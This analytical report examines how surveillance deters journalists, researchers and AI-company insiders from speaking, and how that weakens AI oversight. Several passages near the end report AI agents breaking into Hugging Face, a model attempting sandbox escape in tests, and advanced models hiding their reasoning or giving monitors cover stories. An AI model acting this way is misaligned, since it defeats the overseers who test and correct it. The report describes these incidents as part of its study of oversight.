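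Spyware can also expose a reporter's sources, without a police visit. In January 2025, WhatsApp said spyware from the company Paragon had targeted about 90 WhatsApp users, including journalists. Spyware that takes over a phone can copy messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them, so a secure messaging app gives little protection.

AI would matter mainly in analysing the material that investigators copy from journalists, since search warrants, call logs and spyware all work without it. Reading ten years of a reporter's messages used to take an investigator months, which gave some protection to sources unconnected with the case. Software could summarise every conversation in an afternoon, and the protection of those sources would then depend on the terms of the warrant and the judge who enforces them.

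### The Stanford Daily

*Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, shows in more detail what readers lose. The Stanford Daily is a student newspaper with more than 150 members, some of whom are in the United States on visas. In August 2025, the paper and a student unconnected with it, whom the court calls Jane Doe, sued over two provisions of immigration law. One lets the Secretary of State revoke a visa at any time. The other lets the Secretary make a noncitizen deportable for lawful speech by personally determining that the person's presence would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest.

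The two sides agreed on the facts, so the case went to trial on paper. According to that agreed record, the paper lost material at several stages after the government began arresting noncitizen students in March 2025:

- International students largely stopped talking to the paper's reporters. Those who did talk often refused to do so on the record.
- Many noncitizen writers declined to cover pro-Palestinian protests, and one editor quit.
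- A staff member withheld an article about a vigil at which Jewish and Palestinian families honoured people who had died in Gaza.
- One writer asked the paper to take down all her articles, because some of them concerned foreign affairs. A member of the editorial board asked it to remove an article about the Israeli military.

Like the union members who erased old posts, some students tried to withdraw articles that had been public for months or years. That is a reasonable precaution against an authority that searches people's past, and it would make even more sense against software that examines a first-year student's forgotten article as closely as yesterday's post.

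The students also had a specific reason to worry about newspaper articles. Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, had co-written an opinion piece in the student paper criticising the university's response to student resolutions on Gaza. A State Department official noted that investigators had produced no evidence that Öztürk had supported terrorism or done anything antisemitic, but still recommended revoking her visa. The senior official who approved the revocation named the opinion piece among his main reasons. Federal officers arrested Öztürk in March 2025, and a court ordered her release in May.

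Cases like this were rare. Homeland Security's intelligence analysts received more than 5,000 names of people involved in protests about Israel. They wrote 100 to 200 reports and referred roughly 10 to 50 people to the State Department, or 0.2 to 1 percent of those named. The list included US citizens, who could not be deported. If half the people named were citizens, the rate for noncitizens would be 0.4 to 2 percent.

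A student who had only written for the paper presumably faced a smaller risk than someone already on the list. But even a very small chance of a penalty as severe as deportation can be reason enough to hold back.

Because the government accepted these facts, they are firmer than the allegations in the unions' lawsuit. The parties also agreed that the students who had held back would resume writing and speaking if they no longer felt under threat, which is some evidence that the threat was the cause. The record is much weaker on the size of the effect, because it refers to "many" writers and "numerous" requests without counting them and does not compare the paper's output before and after March 2025. The paper continued to cover Israel and Gaza with its remaining writers, but it quoted fewer noncitizens in those stories and ran fewer opinion pieces by noncitizens.

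On 28 August 2026 Judge Noël Wise ruled for the students, holding that both provisions violate the First Amendment when the government uses them to punish protected speech. Wise also held that they are too vague because they do not tell people what they may say. The government had acknowledged in court that the visa provision gives the Secretary "completely unfettered, unreviewable discretion". It argued that it needs broad powers to manage immigration and foreign affairs, and its officials had testified that there was no policy of revoking visas for protected speech. Wise accepted the government's interest in these areas but found that it had not explained why it needed such broad provisions.

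The judgment declares what the law is without ordering the government to do anything. Only the Supreme Court can issue an injunction against the deportation provision. After declaring the visa provision unconstitutional, Wise considered an injunction against it unnecessary, and pointed out that officials might have to learn who particular students are to obey an order protecting them. People who have kept their names secret out of fear of the government may therefore have to give up some of that secrecy to get individual protection from a court.

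### Researchers who study technology companies

A second case concerns the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members' work is closer to the oversight of AI. It has about 500 members in 47 countries, including academics, fact-checkers and advocacy groups that study social media platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the coalition formed in 2022 after Meta demanded that two New York University researchers abandon a study of how disinformation spreads on its service.

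In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans. An internal memorandum defined the target more broadly, as foreign nationals "responsible for, or complicit in" censorship, along with their immediate families. In December the State Department reportedly told consular officers how to apply the policy to H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreign staff. Officers were to check applicants' work histories and LinkedIn profiles for jobs in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety, the work of preventing abuse on a service. If they found any, they were to try to establish that the applicant was ineligible.

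Later that month Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned the platform X about penalties under European law. The other four worked for non-profits. Two of them, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index and Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, headed member organisations of the coalition. Ahmed was a permanent resident, and Rubio declared him deportable. Rubio told others doing similar work to "reverse course" and said the list could grow.

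The coalition sued in March 2026. It told the court that noncitizen members had refused to put their names to its report on the state of independent technology research, and that it could not find members willing to talk publicly about their work or the policy. Some members had asked it to remove their names from its website. It had stopped holding events in the United States. At its events elsewhere, many people no longer signed in, and they declined to share what they knew with anyone who had not attended. Emma Briant, a British academic at the University of Notre Dame, said that she had censored her writing and now considered the risk of detention before accepting even speaking invitations inside the United States.

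Adapting also took money and time. The coalition planned to spend tens of thousands of dollars splitting its annual meeting in two so that nobody would have to cross a border. It shelved workshops on how researchers can get data from platforms. Those workshops would have helped people start projects that now may never exist, a loss that a survey asking only about abandoned projects would miss.

This evidence comes from an organisation that wanted to win a lawsuit, and some of it from members who testified anonymously. But fear also deters witnesses. If the coalition could not find members willing to speak publicly about the policy's effects, those who did testify were probably among the less frightened, and the court record would understate the fear. No one has counted how many studies the members dropped or narrowed.

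The government argued that members had chosen to withdraw, and that their fears were too subjective to justify a lawsuit. It also argued that the May announcement covered only visas, and that Rubio had decided Ahmed's case separately. According to a May 2026 Law360 summary, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al*, the government says the policy is aimed at noncitizens who help foreign governments censor Americans.

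At a hearing in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a government lawyer said the government was punishing conduct, not speech. Radsch (2026), in *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, reports that Judge James Boasberg pressed the lawyer on what counted as working for a foreign government. Radsch, a coalition member who attended, wondered whether briefing a foreign policymaker would be enough. The answer matters because researchers who want to influence regulation often have to talk to regulators, and many of the regulators with power over American technology companies are in Europe.

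Boasberg sided with the coalition on 14 July 2026. He found that officials had repeatedly described the visa restrictions and the action against Ahmed as parts of one policy, and that the policy probably violated the First Amendment by punishing one side of a debate. Knight Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, by two former legal externs at the group that represents the coalition, notes he accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in excluding foreign officials who censor Americans. He objected that the policy also reached private researchers who favour stricter content moderation.

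The order suspends the policy for everyone it covers, not only coalition members, until the case is decided. The government can still refuse visas on other grounds. Boasberg declined to bar the government from using information from the lawsuit in immigration enforcement because he found the request too broad and the remaining danger too hypothetical. In late November the suspension was still in force, and the coalition was waiting for a ruling on its request to clarify the order, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

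The policy does not mention people who test AI models, but AI developers also employ people in trust and safety and in compliance. A consular officer following the December instructions might well have stopped an applicant who had spent years reducing a chatbot's harmful output. Policies aimed at critics of one industry can easily affect critics of another, since many of the same researchers and companies work in both.

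### What the threats do and do not show about AI

The two cases are good evidence that a credible threat of deportation makes some journalists and researchers say less, but by themselves they do not show any effect of AI monitoring. According to the findings of fact in the Stanford case, human analysts look people up by name, and most of the names come from Canary Mission, the private website that also supplied names in the professors' case. Under the consular instructions, officers were asked to read résumés and online profiles, which people can do without AI, and Rubio could find the head of a well-known organisation without software.

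As with the unions' survey, fear of monitoring cannot be separated from fear of arrest using the agreed facts. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers could describe automated monitoring to some noncitizen writers and human monitoring to others, with the same chance of punishment, then ask both groups to choose which stories to cover. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with journalists.

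As in the professors' case, AI could still extend the search to people who are not on any list, such as a student who wrote one article about a vigil.

Lawsuits also make the effects of threats easier to see than those of secret surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who had spent money to protect their communications challenged foreign intelligence surveillance. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge, treating their fear as speculation because they could not prove that the government was watching them. The government relied on that decision against the technology researchers. Boasberg found their situation different because the State Department had already acted against leaders of two member organisations and publicly promised further action.

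A researcher who suspects secret AI monitoring would find it much harder to show danger than one who has been publicly threatened. Court records are therefore likely to contain many cases of people who fell silent after public threats and few of people who fell silent after covert surveillance, regardless of which is more common.

### Researchers who test AI models

People who test AI models from the outside face a more direct kind of AI-enabled surveillance, because the model's developer can use software to scan every prompt. To find out whether a model helps people make weapons, a researcher has to ask it for help making weapons. The developer's monitoring system may be unable to distinguish this request from one sent by someone who intends to make a weapon, and the developer has good reason to close the accounts of people with that intent.

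*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' terms of service and efforts to prevent misuse discourage honest safety research, because researchers fear suspension or legal action. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The paper proposes that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. It also finds that companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute, partly because they are not independent of the companies' interests.

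In one well-known case from early 2024, the film artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that the image generator Midjourney produced near-copies of frames from popular films. Midjourney banned Southen's account during the work. Southen opened new accounts to continue, and the company banned those too. The bans made the research harder but didn't prevent its publication, though they might have stopped a graduate student whose thesis depended on one account.

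Account bans probably harm thorough studies most. Suppose each test prompt carries an independent 1 percent chance of getting the account suspended. A researcher who needs 50 prompts has about a 61 percent chance of finishing, while one who needs 200 has only about a 13 percent chance. The inputs are invented, and a real monitoring system would probably react to patterns rather than to individual prompts. But if suspension becomes more likely with use, researchers can still publish striking single examples but will find it harder to measure carefully how often a model misbehaves.

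How often this happens is unknown. Developers do not generally publish how many of the accounts they close belong to researchers, and a researcher who avoids a sensitive test for fear of a ban leaves no record. Researchers completed the study that tested ChatGPT as a surveillance assistant in 2026, so outsiders can still run at least some tests of this kind. Outsiders can also download open-weight models and test them on their own computers, where the developer cannot see the prompts, but the most capable models are not available in this form.

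Legal and political pressure can end research even without monitoring. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a dataset used to train image generators contained more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. By then, a congressional subcommittee had subpoenaed the observatory over its research on disinformation, which the subcommittee regarded as censorship. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the observatory lost its funding and leadership under pressure from that inquiry and private lawsuits, and wound down. The dispute was about social media, but the public also lost a group that had found a serious problem in AI training data.

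Researchers with formal access to a developer have less to fear from automated bans but depend on the developer's goodwill and on employees who feel free to answer questions. If staff at OpenAI believe that the company dismissed colleagues for talking to outside evaluators, which it denies, they may give evaluators shorter answers, and the evaluators might never learn what was left out.

### When reporters use AI themselves

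AI also helps journalists. The Panama Papers, which exposed offshore companies in 2016, consisted of about 11.5 million documents, and hundreds of reporters spent a year on them. At the prices assumed earlier for reading messages, even a local newspaper could now use a language model to make a first pass through a leak that only an international consortium could have handled ten years ago.

Reporters have also used AI to find evidence without relying on leaks. In December 2023 The New York Times trained an image-recognition tool to look for bomb craters in satellite pictures of southern Gaza. Reporters checked the results by hand and identified 208 craters that they attributed to 2,000-pound bombs, in an area where Israel had told civilians to go for safety. No source had to take a risk to provide the pictures. If more reporting works like this, surveillance of sources will do less harm,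 and the extra stories could make up for some of those lost because sources are afraid to talk.

An employer with the same AI model as a reporter still has an advantage, because it can search every message and access log it owns, while the reporter can search only material that someone has published, released or leaked. Reporters who upload a confidential file to a commercial chatbot also create another copy and another record that an investigator might obtain from the company.

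AI is therefore likely to help reporters oversee government agencies more than private developers. Agencies that deploy AI produce contracts, budgets and inventories, and much of what the public knows about immigration officers' use of AI comes from such records. Reporters with good software could read far more of them. But a private developer's decision to ignore a failed safety test may be recorded only in a few internal messages, which AI can help a reporter understand only after an employee decides to hand them over.

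## How much AI oversight depends on these channels

If the employee keeps those messages private, the public loses something only when disclosing them would have led to a change that would not otherwise have happened. Four well-known cases from 2024 to 2026 allow a rough test of whether disclosure leads to such changes. These cases probably overstate its effect, because leaks that change nothing rarely become well known.

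### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on controlling future AI systems, left the company on the same day. Kelsey Piper of Vox then reported on the agreement OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. According to the extracts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Those who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

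Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that Saturday, four days after the two departures. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said the company had never enforced the equity clause and that he had not known about it. Piper later reported that documents with Altman's signature gave the company broad power over employees' equity. OpenAI then told former staff in writing that it would not cancel their equity or enforce their promise not to criticise the company.

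The change was quick and made later disclosures easier, because former employees could criticise the company without risking their equity. Formal oversight would probably not have found the agreement. In 2024 the EU's AI Office could not yet demand documents, and California's SB 53 did not exist. Another regulator might have had the power to ask for a company's exit papers, but it would have needed a reason, and the former employees best placed to provide one had promised not to mention the agreement.

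### Meta's chatbot rules

The second case began with an internal Meta document setting out rules for its chatbots, which the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described in August 2025. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. They also let the chatbots give users false medical information and write arguments for the claim that white people are more intelligent than Black people. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters sent it questions.

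Some formal scrutiny preceded the Reuters article. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about AI chatbots in September 2023, nearly two years earlier. In a later letter citing the article, he complained that Meta had not addressed serious questions about the chatbots' effect on young people. A senator's letter cannot compel an answer, so the episode is weak evidence of what a regulator with legal powers would have learned.

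Outsiders had also found part of the problem without a leak. According to LexisNexis, The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and engaged in sexual role-play. A government laboratory could have found the same behaviour by talking to the chatbots. But a company can call a bad answer a malfunction, whereas the leaked document showed that Meta had approved such conversations in writing. Testing alone would not have revealed that approval, though a legal demand for the rules could have, if an official had known to make it.

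### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

The third case concerns AI-enabled surveillance itself. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported, based on several people's accounts, that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced that its terms of service prohibited such use and that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations. On 25 September Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled services, including cloud storage and AI services, to a unit within Israel's defence ministry.

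Microsoft employees had also been protesting the company's involvement in the war, and The New Arab reports that a dozen of them lost their jobs or were arrested after the protests. Smith, the company's president, attributed the review to The Guardian's article. The protests may have made the article harder to ignore, but nobody can separate the two effects.

Microsoft already had some of the evidence. Calcalist reports that the investigators used contracts, financial statements and internal correspondence, and did not look at the unit's own data. They found records of the unit's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. An auditor who saw those records without the article would have seen a military customer with a large storage bill, which is not suspicious in itself. An AI regulator would have been even less likely to examine a foreign army's account.

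Disclosure changed what Microsoft supplied, but there is no good evidence that it reduced the surveillance. The unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article and reportedly planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Lawfare cites Israeli media reports in which military officials said they had backed up the data before losing access.

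### Resignations and staff warnings in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after leaving OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both companies had announced their agents' break-ins that summer, so the public did not depend on Coxon for that information.

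Coxon mainly revealed how worried the people building the models were. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe.

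Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, cites unnamed sources who said OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by AI models. Many cases were not yet public, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. In early October David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and published an essay in The Atlantic. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough", while OpenAI said it kept strengthening its safety practices.

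Politicians reacted quickly but did much less than they proposed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days of Coxon's posts. They suggested a compulsory "kill switch", a pause in advanced AI development and a special committee. House leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four more working days before the November election. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility. In late September President Trump signed an agreement with voluntary steps for AI companies (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

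The companies changed more than the law did. Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all said in September that AI development needed to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Coxon's part in this is uncertain. Izaguirre describes the calls for a slowdown as following Coxon's warnings, while Mills attributes them to the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. Both probably contributed, since the incidents gave the executives a reason to act and Coxon's resignation made it more damaging to appear unconcerned.

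At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, Speaker Julie Menin asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's representative answered "I don't know" and said that even a 1 percent chance would be unacceptable. At the same hearing, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Turner's figure is a personal judgment and could be far too high. Still, lawmakers who had heard only from the companies would not have known that former staff disagreed so strongly with the companies' public confidence.

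Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the exit agreement, both testified under subpoena, a power the council rarely uses. A subpoena can help a willing witness, because it is harder for a company to punish testimony that the law required. But the council knew whom to call because Turner and Kokotajlo had already criticised their former employers in public.

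### The chance that a secret comes out

These cases all became public, so they cannot show how often problems stay hidden. A simple model can at least show when fear matters most. It generalises the earlier example of five employees. If n insiders know of a problem and each independently speaks with probability p, the problem comes out with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People who know | p = 5% | p = 3% | p = 1% |
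|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 46% | 18% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 87% |

With 20 insiders, a fall in p from 5 to 3 percent cuts the chance of disclosure from 64 to 46 percent. With 200, the same fall makes almost no difference. The smallest groups lose the most in relative terms, because if one person stays silent, nobody else is likely to speak. The loss in percentage points is greatest for a group of about 25, since a smaller group of, say, five people was unlikely to disclose anything even before the fall.

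The table treats the fall in p as given, but monitoring adds less risk for people in a small group because they were already obvious suspects. A fall from 5 to 3 percent may be realistic for the small group, and from 5 to 1 percent for the large one. Monitoring could then have the most effect on secrets known to a few dozen people, such as the results of one team's safety test, because the group is large enough for monitoring to add to the risk but too small to guarantee that somebody speaks.

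The model's weakest assumption is that insiders decide independently whether to speak. Colleagues work under the same contracts, use the same monitored accounts and hear about the same dismissals, so they tend to become frightened at the same time. Suppose insiders are calm half of the time, when each has a 6 percent chance of speaking, and frightened the other half, when nobody speaks. Each insider's average chance of speaking is still 3 percent. But with 200 insiders, the chance that at least one discloses the problem falls from 99.8 to about 50 percent, because nobody speaks in the frightened half, however many know. With 20 insiders, it falls from 46 to about 35 percent.

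OpenAI's exit agreement is a real example of shared fear. Each departure added someone who could have disclosed the agreement, but everyone who received it faced the same threat to their equity. The size of the group therefore protected against secrecy much less than the table suggests.

People who speak publicly can also encourage others to do so. After Coxon's posts, Hubinger and another current Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, publicly expressed the same fear under their own names. Later speakers can make an already public problem more believable, and a politician may find it harder to dismiss several current employees than one former employee.

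Disclosure also helps only if somebody acts on it. If authorities or companies respond to one in five disclosed problems, a fall in p from 5 to 3 percent among 20 insiders reduces the chance of a response from about 13 to 9 percent. A chilling effect therefore does less damage to oversight when a government already ignores warnings.

### What formal oversight can find by itself

If regulators could get the same facts directly, they would not need people to take personal risks to reveal them. The main ways to do this are compulsory incident reports, mandated audits and government testing.

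When the law requires a company to report incidents, regulators don't have to rely on an employee coming forward. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares laws from California, New York and Illinois that include this requirement. However, companies only have to report the events that the law defines. California's SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

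Companies and whistleblowers also cannot report problems that nobody in the company has noticed. Kokotajlo told the New York council that OpenAI took days to discover what its agents had done, even though the agents had scored reasonably well on tests of whether they behaved as intended. He argued that the companies' ability to notice such problems was poor and getting worse.

Too many reports can be almost as unhelpful to a regulator as too few. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its sandbox, an isolated test environment, in 1.5 percent of runs. Anthropic had designed the test so that the model could complete the task only by escaping. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, most of little interest to a regulator. An employee who could identify the five that alarmed the safety team would save the regulator a lot of work.

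Audits give an outsider the right to look inside the company. They suit questions an auditor can ask every year, such as whether the company followed its own safety procedures. Illinois will require large developers to undergo audits from 2028. Such an investigation can work quickly once it has a lead. In the Microsoft review, investigators used ordinary business records to confirm parts of The Guardian's story within six weeks. Without the story, they would have had to search a vast number of customer accounts for uses that the records might not reveal.

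Auditors also depend on employees to explain what the records mean, so protecting employees' conversations with auditors could improve audits even if nobody leaked anything to the press.

Government testing depends least on insiders, because officials can run a model and see for themselves what it does. Its main weakness is access. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A law that requires tests only before a public release would not cover such models, and outside researchers could not buy access to them. Employees might then be the only people outside management who knew what the models could do.

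Test results may also become harder to trust. Mills' sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A model that behaves well when it detects a test could pass a government examination and then misbehave in daily use. The staff who use it every day would have a better chance of noticing, although the same sources fear that future models will deceive them too.

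Laws also lag behind new dangers. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the speeds of AI and political institutions to those of the hobbits and Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Legislators have to define a reportable incident before companies must report it, but an engineer can describe a new kind of failure on the day it happens.

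Formal oversight therefore seems best able to replace insiders when the problem is familiar and visible in a model's behaviour. It would probably have caught the Meta chatbots' conversations, and a better-drafted law would have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. It works poorly as a replacement when the important fact is what managers knew, what a customer did with a product, or that the company's own experts do not believe its assurances. Some measures try to combine formal oversight with insiders' reports. One proposal before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, which could partly compensate them for the harm of being identified.

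### The abundance of criticism in 2026

The events of 2026 are also evidence against the whole claim. OpenAI was reportedly using AI to find leakers, and it had just dismissed three safety researchers. Yet in November more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to a news outlet for a single story. So many sources would be hard to explain if monitoring had seriously frightened staff at these companies.

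This is a strong argument against the idea that surveillance has already silenced AI companies' employees, but weaker evidence that surveillance has had no effect. Not all of the sources worked at the companies, and nobody knows how many more would have spoken without monitoring. The sources also stayed anonymous and mostly described opinions and general patterns. People who fear being traced would likely do the same, though sources have many other reasons to be vague.

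These warnings may have been unusually easy to give because fear of dangerous AI is common among safety researchers. Senior staff such as Hubinger express it openly, so an employee who does the same is following a group norm. Penney's conformity theory would predict less silence here than on a subject where colleagues disagree or stay quiet. An engineer who objects to a customer's use of AI for surveillance may have fewer allies. Turner says he tried to stop Google's Pentagon contract, which he described as having no restrictions on "mass spying", and sent the head of Google DeepMind 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. By his account, two policy executives never finished evaluating the proposals, and Google signed the contract.

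Well-paid AI researchers can also take risks that other people cannot. Coxon could afford to give up his equity and leave the industry. A content moderator, a contractor on a visa or a clerk in an agency that uses a faulty AI system may know of harm that is just as serious but have no savings. Many warnings from leading laboratories are therefore little evidence of whether such people speak up.

### Whether dangerous technology requires more surveillance

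Some people would accept a chilling effect to prevent a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for those with both good and bad effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

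Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and police who act only after a crime would be too late. To survive, such a world would need to stop almost everyone who tried. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck, with cameras and microphones connected to software that alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He argues that a technology as dangerous as easily made nuclear weapons might require this, but he does not propose introducing it now, and he recognises that a tyrant could misuse it.

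If AI could help anyone make a weapon of mass destruction, the argument for watching everybody would apply to AI directly. But as long as only a few companies can build the most dangerous models, an authority can watch those companies, their data centres and the AI agents themselves, and does not need to read the posts of people who object to a data centre. The argument becomes stronger if such models leak or run on ordinary computers, because the danger could then come from anyone.

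Bostrom's argument also changes when the danger comes from a powerful institution rather than a lone terrorist. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a leading developer that was testing them. Staff are among the few people who can warn others about mistakes like that, and broad surveillance may silence them. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 percent from outsiders and 1 percent from institutions' mistakes. If surveillance halves the first risk but raises the second by a quarter, the total falls from 2 to 1.75 percent. If the risk from institutions' mistakes instead starts at 3 percent, the same surveillance raises the total from 4 to 4.25 percent. Nobody knows the true figures, and people who disagree about surveillance often disagree about which danger is larger.

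A supporter of Bostrom could reply that a well-designed system would watch for weapons and leave whistleblowers alone. That would be better than indiscriminate monitoring, but potential whistleblowers would have to believe that the system ignored them. An engineer cannot inspect the rules of a secret system, so they may stay quiet even if its operators have no interest in critics.

### Whether weaker scrutiny leads to more surveillance

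The links in the claim might also form a loop. Surveillance discourages people from speaking, so the public and formal overseers learn less. With less scrutiny, companies and governments find it easier to expand surveillance, which discourages still more people.

Such a loop does not necessarily make surveillance grow without limit. Suppose that a 10 percent increase in surveillance reduces disclosures by 3 percent, that this weakens oversight by 2 percent, and that weaker oversight allows surveillance to grow by another 1 percent. The next round adds a tenth of a percent, and the total increase settles at about 11.1 percent, only slightly more than the original 10. Surveillance would keep growing only if each round were at least as large as the one before.

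The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. The Microsoft case suggests scrutiny can restrict surveillance, since the company kept supplying the unit until reporters described the surveillance. It also suggests the restriction can be weak, because the unit was able to move its data elsewhere. In Turner's account of the Pentagon contract, by contrast, objections inside a company failed and the contract went ahead without the limits he wanted. In China, police purchases helped face-recognition companies develop more products, which could strengthen the loop by making later surveillance cheaper. No study appears to have followed one company or government through a full round of the loop.

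When surveillance becomes public, it can instead increase scrutiny by provoking lawsuits, protests and resignations. Surveillance also grows for reasons unrelated to weak oversight, such as falling prices and real security threats, so a rise in both surveillance and silence would not prove that each was causing the other. Most studies of chilling find small average effects, which suggests the loop is weak where people face mild penalties and can turn to independent courts and newspapers. It could be much stronger where a government punishes its critics severely and controls the courts and the press, because the backlash that would otherwise slow the loop may never start.

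## Limits on surveillance and whether they restore speech

A limit on surveillance could slow such a loop, but people will speak more freely only if the limit changes what they expect to happen to them. It can restrict either the monitoring or the punishment that follows. In the earlier example from the model of Daymude and colleagues, halving the penalty under total surveillance reduces self-censorship about as much as cutting surveillance from total to light.

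People also have to know about the change and believe it. If a police force quietly deletes its face database, it can no longer use the database to arrest organisers in advance, but protesters who haven't heard will stay as cautious as before. If the force falsely announces a deletion, people who believe the announcement may speak up and get caught.

### Bans on face recognition and social media monitoring

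The EU's AI Act has one of the broadest bans. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to respond to an imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism, and to search for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing these uses. A court or independent authority must then approve each one, although in an emergency police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours.

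These conditions rule out scanning a crowd live to find people whose only offence is joining an unauthorised march. But police can identify people in a crowd the next day from recordings, and the Act's rules for recorded footage are weaker. They require approval for searches for a particular suspect and forbid untargeted searches. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these rules until December 2027, along with others for "high-risk" systems. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for national security. Its ban on software that infers political opinions from people's faces does not cover software that infers them from posts.

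In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned events, which soon included Budapest Pride. Organisers estimated that up to 200,000 people marched that June anyway. The penalty was only a fine, and police could hardly fine so many people, so the turnout is little evidence of whether face recognition would deter people from smaller protests or when punishments are harsher.

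American limits on surveillance are mostly local. Matulionyte and Zalnieriute (2024), in *Power and Protest*, list bans on government face recognition in San Francisco, Berkeley and some Massachusetts municipalities, and state bans on using it with police body cameras. California's body-camera ban expired in 2023. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had got around the city's ban by asking other agencies to run searches. A city ban also does not stop immigration officers from using a federal app to scan faces there.

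Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress bar any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from using AI to analyse sentiment across whole populations' social media posts. Police could still follow a particular suspect's public posts. The group argues that population-wide monitoring threatens people on both the left and the right, and cites a Postal Service programme that in 2021 tracked right-wing accounts discussing protests against lockdowns. The proposal would not stop a private group from compiling names and giving them to the government, as Canary Mission did. An agency might also argue that the ban does not cover software that searches for plans to block a road, because such software does not measure sentiment.

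Banning face recognition can make it harder for police to find missing people and suspects. Matulionyte and Zalnieriute cite a claim by Indian police that the technology helped them identify 3,000 missing children in New Delhi in four days. In Wales, police scanned more than 50,000 faces at public gatherings between January and August 2019 and identified nine people for arrest, or about one for every 5,600 faces. Whether the scanning was worthwhile depends on what the nine had done and whether police could have found them another way.

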